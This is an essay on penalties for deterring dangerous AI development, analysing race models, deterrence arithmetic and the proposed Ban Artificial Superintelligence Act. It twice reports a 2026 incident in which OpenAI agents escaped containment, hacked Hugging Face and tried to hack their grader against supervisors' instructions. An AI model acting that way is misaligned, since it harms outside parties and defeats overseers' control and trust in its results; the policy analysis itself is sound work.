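# Punishing individuals, firms and nations to deter dangerous AI development, and why political support for it may be weak

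## Who would be punished, for what, and what deterrence means

Many proposals to slow or stop the development of very powerful artificial intelligence rely on punishing those who break the rules. Researchers and executives could go to prison, companies could be fined or shut down, and states could face economic sanctions or even military force. The main purpose of these penalties is deterrence, which means preventing an act by convincing the person deciding that the expected penalty outweighs the expected gain. Most of the proposals target superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, and work that might lead to it.

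Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 calculations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for a halt, propose this ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Now suppose a company has the chips and staff for a training run five times the limit, and believes the run would give it the best product on the market. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about that many calculations, by the paper's estimate. What would stop the company from going ahead?

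Whether a punishment deters depends on who is deciding. An engineer who refuses to start the training run risks a salary but can find other work, so the threat of prison should weigh heavily, unless the engineer thinks a colleague would do it anyway and nobody would find out. A company cannot go to prison, so it weighs a fine against the revenue it hopes for, which may be enormous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A government has no court above it and may want the model for itself. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that states talk in public about economic and scientific leadership while privately seeing a possible military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons.

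### Why being first rewards cutting safety

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states gain by being first, which tempts them to cut safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for that team as a disaster.

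In the version of the model where no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n with n teams. Teams keep cutting safety until the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) (or zero, if μ is at least as large as en). With e and μ both set to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five, even though no team wants a disaster.

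Halving the enmity makes the two-team race perfectly safe, but a race among five teams still carries a 60% risk. If both teams can see each other's capabilities, the two-team risk at full enmity rises from 50% to 67%. This complicates the design of an enforcement system, because inspectors who publish each team's progress could intensify the race they are policing. The useful finding is that more rivals and more hostility both reduce caution, at least in this version of the model. The percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts for real laboratories.

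*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support, though only from an idealised game. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and once both players had chosen it, they were more likely to keep choosing it. If real companies behave at all like this, the laboratory in second or third place is the most likely to break the rules, and a penalty that would deter the leader may not be enough to deter a laboratory that is behind.

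Armstrong and colleagues left punishment out of their model. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds a simple form of it by giving a developer who ignores safety some chance of being found out at each step of the race. This makes recklessness riskier for the developer, as well as dangerous for everyone else.

The heads of the laboratories describe their position in much the same terms. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei said something similar about slowing down a month later, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. In September the four biggest laboratories endorsed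 a slower pace within nine hours of one another, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If they mean what they say, a penalty also reassures a company that wants to slow down that its rivals cannot profit by carrying on. Scepticism is also reasonable. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

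### Individuals, firms and states

*Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) sorts the possible builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system not confined to one kind of task) into state, corporate and rogue actors. States want strategic advantage. Companies want to be first to market, and some will compromise on safety to do so. Rogue actors are individuals or small groups with no national or corporate agenda who build at home or in secret, possibly with malicious intent.

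Punishment could target individuals (whether they work alone or for someone else), firms or states. These targets overlap, since one training run could expose an engineer to prison, the employer to closure and the host country to sanctions. The individuals whom a criminal law could most easily reach are employees and executives of well-known companies rather than rogues, because they are easy to identify and have careers to lose. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their proposal would restrict.

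Rogue builders matter less today than Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy feared, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but that may not last. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 calculations to reach now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and there would be far more people to watch.

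Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy suggested that the watching could be done by either a joint international AGI project modelled on the International Space Station or a global watchdog with jurisdiction in every country and lawful authority to freeze or terminate a forbidden programme. They thought the watchdog less likely to come about, since it is perhaps easier to bring people together to do something than to create a group that tells everyone else what not to do. Their reasoning is sound, because a joint project gives each member a share of something, while a watchdog mostly takes things away and needs the consent of the members with the most to lose. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also repeat a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that outright bans may backfire by making the forbidden work more alluring. That seems less of a worry for a project that costs millions of dollars than for something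 a teenager could do on a laptop.

### What punishment is for

Deterrence is one of four purposes that people commonly give for punishment, and arguments about AI penalties often run them together.

Incapacitation removes the means of offending, for example by seizing chips, deleting a model, closing a laboratory, bombing a data centre or locking up the only person who knows how to run the project. It works even on someone who does not care about the penalty or does not believe in the danger. Deterrence works only if the person knows the rule, expects to be caught and minds the consequences. A penalty that fails completely as a deterrent can still do some good, because a company that ignored every threat cannot train a model on chips it no longer has.

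Retribution punishes wrongdoers in proportion to their blame. Blame is hard to settle for dangerous AI development because many of the people involved sincerely think that they are the careful ones and that someone worse would otherwise build it first. Compensation makes the wrongdoer pay the victims. Aguirre's plan includes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning that their developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. The threat of paying may also deter developers, but only up to the value of what they own.

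If an AI kills everyone, two of these purposes no longer apply, because nobody is left to be compensated or to blame the culprit. Punishment can help only before extinction, by deterring or incapacitating people who have not yet hurt anyone. That calls for before-harm penalties, which punish taking a forbidden risk, rather than after-harm penalties, which apply only once damage has occurred.

Monitoring alone does not deter either. Amodei's September plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, similar to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is right about deterrence, though an evaluator who can publish a damaging report has some power over a company's reputation.

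### The acts a law could punish

The easiest limit to define is a compute threshold, which caps the number of calculations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors can check compliance with such a threshold, and developers can know before starting a training run whether it is legal.

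Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and it is getting worse. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that developers' spending of compute on "reasoning training", a stage that follows the main training run, was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Because that stage adds so much ability per calculation, a model could stay well under a legal limit and still exceed the abilities the limit was meant to catch. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 calculations. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. That is certainly true of an agreement that sets its limit at 10^26, but the 10^24 ceiling is a hundred times lower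 and would still catch a great deal.

Some in the industry would measure the model instead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based partly on "loss", a score for how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Loss does not reflect the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it has some of the same weakness as counting calculations.

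A law could also forbid building a system with listed abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders's office of a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This approach directly targets the systems people fear, but Scher and colleagues point out that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. A developer might therefore commit the offence before anyone could know it, and a penalty cannot deter people from an act they don't know they are committing.

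Research is even harder to define. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that companies couldn't escape by relabelling their work. They concluded that it is better to count harmless work as dangerous than to count dangerous work as harmless. That is sensible for a cap on a company's computing budget, which is what they had in mind, but it would be alarming in a criminal statute, because people could go to prison for harmless work.

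Unsafe release is the most familiar kind of offence, similar to selling a dangerous drug or car. But release comes late in an AI system's development, and harm can happen first. A rule about releasing products to customers would not have covered the 2026 incident that Amodei says helped change his mind, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance.

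Another group of offences involves concealment, such as hiding chips, lying to inspectors, or disguising one large training run as several small ones. Scher and colleagues would ban any cluster stronger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An offence like this is easier to prove than the others, because a prosecutor need only show that the owner had the chips and kept them out of monitoring, not that the model was dangerous.

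### Political will, and two claims about it

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Aguirre calls political and social will the "key missing ingredient". Neither says much about what political will consists of, and the phrase covers at least three things that can exist without one another.

A legislature or a group of states first has to adopt the penalty. Somebody then has to pay for enforcement and accept the other losses it brings. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Finally, the authorities have to use the penalty against the powerful, such as a company on which the stock market depends or a state with nuclear weapons. Adoption is often the easiest of these steps. American export rules once banned sending strong encryption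 software abroad without a licence, but the software went abroad anyway. A penalty deters only if it is a credible threat, meaning that the target believes the authorities will carry it out even though doing so hurts them too.

One common explanation for weak political will is that the danger is speculative and has no precedent. Even Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, who take the danger seriously, wrote in 2018 that the power of AGI remained "firmly in the realm of speculative fiction" and called it "unprecedented". Amodei says it is easy to dismiss the OpenAI incident because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Scher and colleagues counter that societies already take stringent precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against risks hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts give. Whether voters and ministers reason that way about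 a technology that has not yet caused a disaster is an empirical question.

Another explanation is that AI is not clearly a weapon. It has both civilian and military uses, and most people encounter it as a chatbot. Sanders and Casar compare their proposed prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If the public does not see AI as similar to nuclear weapons, those terms may seem far too harsh.

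Both explanations could be true, and the main obstacle could still be something else. Amodei accepts that the danger is serious and wants AI companies to slow down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be developed safely. Someone who holds that view is already convinced of the danger, and classifying AI as a weapon might only strengthen their case for building it first.

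## How certain and how severe a penalty must be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offenders as people who weigh what they expect to gain from an offence against what they expect to lose. By this reasoning, economists expect a threat of punishment to deter when p × F is greater than G, where p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty in money and G is the gain from the offence.

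Suppose a company expects a forbidden training run to bring in $10 billion. With a 20% chance of punishment, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion to deter it, because 20% of $50 billion is $10 billion. With an 80% chance, the penalty only has to exceed $12.5 billion. A company that discounts the future at 20% a year treats a dollar due in five years as worth about 40 cents today, so a five-year court case multiplies the required penalty by about two and a half.

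| Chance of punishment | Delay | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | $50 billion |
| 80% | none | $12.5 billion |
| 20% | five years | about $124 billion |
| 80% | five years | about $31 billion |

The three properties of a penalty that affect deterrence are usually called certainty (how likely it is), severity (how heavy it is) and celerity (how soon it follows the act).

The certainty of a penalty is the chance that a company actually pays it, which is lower than the chance of discovery. Inspectors have to notice the illegal training run and trace it to the company, then prosecutors have to win the case and collect the money. If each of the four steps succeeds 70% of the time, the company pays only about 24% of the time. Companies act on their own estimate of these odds, so a secret inspection programme deters nobody until they hear about it.

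The rule assumes that an offender who pays the penalty still keeps the gain. If the authorities also take the gain away, for instance by deleting the model, the fine can be smaller. It must still exceed $40 billion if the chance of punishment is 20%, but only $2.5 billion if the chance is 80%.

As the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics summarises his argument, Becker sought the amount of crime that minimises society's total loss, rather than no crime at all, and the state reaches this optimal amount by choosing the punishment and the chance of conviction together. Inspectors and courts are expensive, while raising a statutory penalty costs almost nothing, so rare but enormous penalties can seem to save money. For an offence that could kill everyone, the optimal amount must be very close to zero, so it would make little sense to save money on inspectors.

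### Certainty and severity in practice

The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more reliably than the severity of the sentence. Visible policing reduces crime, but making long sentences longer adds little. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found, in a 2017 review, good evidence that crime falls when there are more police and weaker evidence that it falls when sentences are harsher. Real offenders therefore don't seem to follow Becker's simple condition, in which doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the penalty.

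Severity also has some effect. Kenneth Wolpin's study of England and Wales between 1894 and 1967 found that crime fell as either the probability or the severity of punishment rose. But the two effects are hard to separate in national crime figures, and later research has tended to find that certainty deters more.

Much of this evidence concerns theft, violence and drugs, and people often commit those offences when they are young, drunk or in a hurry. A large training run takes months of planning by people with lawyers, who can read a statute and estimate the likely penalty. A severe penalty should therefore do more to deter an AI company than a burglar. However, a burglar who offends every week learns roughly how often the police catch people. Only a few companies will ever consider breaking a frontier AI law, and most would do so only once, so their executives would have to guess the odds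 of being caught, and those who built their careers on risky bets that succeeded may well guess too low.

Another reason to favour certainty over severity is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth $20 billion stands to gain $10 billion, deterring it takes a better than even chance of punishment, however large a penalty the law allows. Regulators can raise that chance by monitoring chips and data centres, but they cannot raise the maximum the company can lose.

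### Penalties that nobody can collect

Unlike burglary, forbidden AI work could put the offender beyond punishment through its own outcome. Complete success may make the project's owner too powerful for any court to punish, and catastrophic failure may leave no court to do it. A penalty imposed only after the outcome is known therefore reaches the offender only in the cases between those extremes.

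If a company with the same $10 billion gain and 20% chance of punishment also expects a 30% chance of escaping the law's reach and a 10% chance of catastrophe, a penalty could be collected in only 60% of futures. The chance of paying falls from 20% to 12%, so the penalty has to exceed $83 billion. These percentages are invented, but any chance of escape or catastrophe raises the penalty needed. A founder who thinks only about success, and is sure that success means escape, is indifferent to the size of the fine. Penalties imposed before any harm, for instance for buying unregistered chips or starting the training run, avoid this problem because the company is still within the law's reach.

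Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of dying in a catastrophe is not enough to deter an offender from causing it. Tan models two players deciding when to deploy an AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything, and if the system goes wrong both players suffer the same loss, D. In a simplified version, where V is the prize for deploying first and D is already weighted by its probability, the leader gets V − D and the follower gets 0 − D. Going first is better by V, however large D is, because D is subtracted from both payoffs.

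The result is what Tan calls a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which both players race even though deploying has a negative expected payoff once they count the risk. A larger D widens the region because it pushes back the point at which deployment becomes worth the risk without moving the point at which fear of the rival triggers the race.

The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead anyway and just as dangerously. Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose whether to race before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. This second model fits if laboratories still believe that their rivals might stop, in which case the shared danger can restrain them.

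Tan's remedy is a private liability, which falls only on whoever deploys and so does not cancel out. The suicide region closes when that liability reaches 2D, the combined loss of the two players. But if D includes human extinction, nobody could pay 2D or collect it. Tan accepts that enforcement fails after an existential event but maintains that the threat still works beforehand. A developer cannot tell in advance whether a failure will be survivable, and the same flaw could cause either kind, so punishing survivable failures discourages both. This seems partly right, but the deterrent is limited by how much liability the developer expects from survivable accidents and how much money it has to lose, and both amounts are well below 2D.

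Tan also doubts that smaller disasters alone would slow the race, since the prize for winning would remain. Inspections help while the systems are under development but leave a dangerous final stage, when a player close to success may be tempted to break out. For that stage, Tan suggests sharing the winner's prize so that coming second is less terrible. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on this with a voluntary fund, which the racers would finance out of the surplus from the race. The fund would speed up safety research until deployment became worth the risk. This would remove the need to punish anyone, but only if the leading players joined.

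*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a similar trap using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous when it arrives depends on whether the market is above or below that same size. A fine takes resources away, so it could make the firm's remaining work safer or more reckless, depending on the market's size.

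### A race in which developers copy the winners

A laboratory's reward for cutting safety depends on what its rivals do, which Becker's model of a lone offender leaves out. The Anh Han of Teesside University and co-authors study this with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best move. Their basic model, in *To regulate or not*, is a race of W rounds between two developers. In each round a developer plays either SAFE, which costs c and advances it at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and advances it at a faster speed, s. The two share the round's market revenue, b, in proportion to their speeds.

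With the values the paper mostly uses (b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5), and nobody checking, a developer earns the following in each round:

| Developer's choice | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

Without detection, a developer earns more by choosing UNSAFE whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch an unsafe developer, it earns nothing that round and a safe rival takes all the revenue. Against a safe rival, the unsafe developer's expected payoff falls from 2.4 as the chance of detection rises. Becker's condition for deterrence is met when that chance passes about 58%, because the payoff then drops below the 1 that a safe developer earns.

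The prize, B, greatly changes these payoffs. If B is 10,000 and safe developers take 100 rounds to finish the race, two safe developers split the prize and average 51 each per round, including revenue. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, averaging about 152 per round. But it loses everything if disaster strikes, which happens with probability p<sub>r</sub> for a developer that is never safe. At a 60% chance of disaster, its average falls to 61. That is still more than 51, so safe developers have a reason to switch. If both switch, each averages only 31.

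Even certain detection would hardly help here, because the penalty is far too small. A developer that inspectors catch in every round immediately loses all its revenue, but it keeps its speed and its chance at the prize, and still averages 60.

*To regulate or not* divides short races like this one into three zones. Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% when s is 1.5. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. In the model, speed is the better choice below 33%, and above 78% the danger to the developer is enough of a deterrent. Regulation is justified only in the dilemma zone between the two, where developers would all gain from safety but drift away from it. With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows upwards until the top zone disappears, because one reckless team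 is enough to win.

In very long races, the prize is too distant to matter much, and each round's revenue matters more. Detection then has a strong effect, and the problem in the model reverses, because heavy monitoring can suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the group. If superintelligence is as close as its leading developers believe, the results for short races are the relevant ones.

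### Where punishment helps and where it over-regulates

Since a fine on revenue has so little effect in a short race, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) tests penalties that reduce speed. It adds a player who always works safely and, after seeing a rival play UNSAFE, slows that rival down, which also slows the punisher. The paper suggests that this could represent reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate.

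If the sanction takes 1 off both speeds, the unsafe developer falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher stops completely. The unsafe developer still wins, but in 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth much less per round. Safety can then spread when the chance of disaster is above about 60%, rather than 78%. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both developers, the dilemma zone disappears because neither can finish and collect the prize.

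It is surprising that such an inefficient punishment works, because in most models of cooperation, punishing others is worthwhile only when it hurts the target much more than the punisher. It works in a short race because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it loses little by stopping. Governments should be careful about copying this, though, as a safe company with shareholders may not be willing to halt its own work to slow down a rival.

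Enforcement in the model can also weaken. When all developers are safe, those who would punish earn exactly the same as those who wouldn't, so the willingness to punish can fade. Unsafe developers then return and do well until punishers spread again. Real enforcement agencies can similarly lose their budgets after a long quiet period.

Punishment that slows its target much more than the punisher creates a different problem, because it also holds back development when the chance of disaster is low. If punishing cuts the safe developer's speed by 0.3, to 0.7, and the unsafe developer's by 1, to 0.5, the safe developer wins, but after about 142 rounds instead of 67. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because the developers as a group would have earned more by moving fast. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoids that loss but is usually less effective in the dilemma zone.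 Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk is unknown, and strong sanctions once it is clearly high.

When s is 1.5, "over-regulation" includes penalizing work with up to a one-in-three chance of disaster. Such work can count as beneficial in the model because a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's own winnings, and welfare is measured as the developers' average payoff. *To regulate or not* also tries versions in which the other racers share the damage, with similar results for short races, but this welfare measure still leaves out harm to billions of bystanders. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, the same arithmetic would put the break-even risk at about 3% instead of 33%, and for extinction it would be smaller still. The finding is therefore a poor argument against penalties for building superintelligence, though it is a good one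 against harsh penalties for ordinary AI products.

A penalty can also be too weak. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which developers along a supply chain invest in both performance and safety, and a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. A low minimum can make the final product less safe than no minimum would. Better-designed rules can benefit every developer, because each can rely on the others to keep to a stated plan. Regulating only one company in the chain cannot achieve the full gain.

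### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator that does not know the risk cannot tell which zone it is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting the two developers choose before each race whether to commit to working safely, at a small cost. If both commit and one cheats, the other developer or an outside institution punishes the cheater by slowing it down. A developer that never committed is not punished for working unsafely.

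This works in the model, despite sounding far too lenient, because signatories work safely only with partners who have also signed and play UNSAFE against anyone who refuses. Refusing therefore brings no head start. Where risk is low, developers mostly decline to sign and move fast. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy is to sign, keep the promise and punish cheats. If punishing cheats also does the punisher a lot of harm, some developers sign and cheat anyway.

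Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares the three approaches. For a short race with s at 1.5, the results look roughly like this:

| Chance of disaster | Best for the developers | No sanctions | Sanctions on all unsafe work | Sanctions on broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed | Too much caution if sanctions are cheap and strong | Mostly speed |
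| 33% to 78% | Safety | Mostly unsafe | Safer | Much safer |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |

This design is attractive for ordinary AI risks because it punishes dishonesty, which is easier to define than danger, and because companies that have signed a contract cannot easily complain about its terms. It has a serious flaw for superintelligence because the pressure to sign comes from the threat that everyone else will race recklessly against those who refuse. Carrying out that threat could cause the disaster the agreement is meant to prevent. A treaty that bans the work for everyone gives up the model's protection against over-regulation, but it does not depend on anyone racing.

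### Unequal players and real people

All these models simplify by assuming that players know at once when a rival has cut corners, that punishers never accuse an innocent company, and that nobody lobbies, appeals or moves abroad. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review Han co-wrote, adds that such models mostly assume one winner takes everything, although several AI companies may go on sharing the market. The models also ignore users, who could lose trust in a careless company after a scandal and punish it faster than a court would.

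Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, relax a different assumption, that every developer competes with every other on equal terms. They modelled the race on networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour fell across nearly the whole range of risks and speeds, which reduced the need for regulation. They also suggest that intervening with a small, influential minority could change how everyone else behaves. If that holds in practice, an agency with a limited budget should make sure it punishes the laboratories that others imitate.

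People are harder to predict than any of these players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Han co-wrote, 338 people played the two-developer race for money, with the same revenue table as above. A setback could wipe out all the winner's earnings from the task, and each unsafe choice raised the chance of one, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In theory, starting safe and then copying the rival becomes the only stable strategy at 90%. But people chose UNSAFE about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

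This result suggests that certainty alone may not be enough to deter people. However, the setback was an accident in the game, and people may react differently to a penalty that an authority imposes for breaking a rule. The most consistent predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and do not treat it as proof of cause. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has language models play it. Frontier models followed more extreme strategies than people do, so they are doubtful substitutes for human executives in testing a penalty.

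If real laboratories respond to one another as those 338 people did, stopping one unsafe project would help restrain the others. But a large fine on one laboratory may do little if the others can see a rival still breaking the rules.

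## Criminal penalties for individuals

The threat of prison can deter people who would let their employer absorb any other penalty, because a company can pay an employee's fine but cannot serve the employee's sentence. Criminal law has to be more exact than a treaty or a licence, because a prosecutor must convince a jury that a particular person did a forbidden act, with a forbidden state of mind, in a place where the court has jurisdiction.

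The most ambitious attempt so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September as S. 5493. Individuals who break it would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face dissolution.

### What the bill would forbid

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. The first summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office included systems that match human performance or could easily be modified to do so. Today's best models arguably do that already. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that under the bill as introduced, a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other half of the definition, on disempowering humanity, now also covers destroying it.

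A ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, so the bill also covers "precursors". Del Schlangen explains in a critical November 2026 article for Reason, a libertarian magazine, that a precursor characteristic is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Stan notes that the sponsors' summary of the bill treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also mentioned subverting shutdown commands in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

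Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the listed traits, even for use inside their own company, and the sponsors want the penalties to cover attempts too. The penalties would be broad and would apply before any harm occurred. "Possess" could cover a student who has downloaded a free model that is good at hacking, and "fund" could cover a pension scheme with shares in the developer.

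Separately, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 calculations or more. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The threshold is ten times the ceiling Scher and colleagues propose.

### Intent, knowledge or recklessness

Suppose an engineer starts a training run that produces a model able to hack into computers. The engineer acted with intent if that was the goal, and with knowledge if they were practically certain that the model would gain this ability. Under the usual American definition, the engineer acted recklessly if they consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk, for example by going ahead after a smaller version had already shown some hacking ability. Schlangen points out in Reason that the bill's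 criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

There is a good case for making recklessness sufficient for criminal liability. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training, so a law that required proof that they knew what the model could do would give laboratories an incentive not to test their models.

The OpenAI incident that the sponsors cite shows how hard it can be to hold an individual criminally responsible. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of the company's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions, but AI agents can't be imprisoned. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to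 discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which gives little reason to think that an employee intended it. A recklessness standard could cover the people who set up the exercise, but only if they knew about the risk and ignored it.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues for strict liability, under which prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty state of mind. American courts resist this for serious crimes. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who owned a rifle that could fire automatically, because the trial court had not required the government to prove that he knew it could. The offence carried up to ten years in prison, and the Supreme Court took this heavy penalty as a sign that Congress had meant to require knowledge. Strict liability would suit a fine or the loss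 of a licence much better than a 20-year sentence.

### Executives, engineers and funders

An engineer may see only a small part of a project, whereas an executive approves its budget and can stop it. US food law offers one way to hold executives criminally liable. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a company warehouse. Prosecutors only had to show that he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to use it.

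Park was fined $250. Two egg-company executives later got three months in prison under the same rule after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not proved that they knew about the contamination. Stewart Parnell, who ran a peanut company and knowingly shipped contaminated food, got 28 years in 2015. A similar rule for AI would give every chief executive a reason to find out what their company's training runs were producing. It could justify a short prison sentence, but probably not 20 years.

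The ban on funding is harder to judge. A recklessness requirement should protect ordinary shareholders, who know nothing about individual training runs. A venture capitalist who sits on the board and votes for the computing budget would be much more exposed to prosecution. The threat might deter such investors fairly well, because they have many other investments to choose from.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

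The US Code only partly supports the sponsors' comparison of their 20-year maximum with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

| Federal offence | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Wilfulness or knowledge | Up to 20 years |
| Making nuclear weapons material abroad without authorisation | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years, or life if meant to harm the US or help a foreign nation |
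| Developing a biological weapon | Knowledge | Up to life |
| Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
| Making or possessing smallpox virus without authorisation | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Developing a chemical weapon | Knowledge | Any term of years, and life or death if somebody dies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

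Helping a terrorist power's weapons programme carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, and building an atomic bomb carries a minimum of 25, so the bill is more lenient than its sponsors suggest. It also covers more conduct, because the weapons offences require at least knowledge and the bill does not. This breadth matters more than the length of the sentence, because a laboratory can quite easily build a model that hacks computers without intending to, whereas nobody can build an atomic bomb by accident. These comparisons don't settle whether AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

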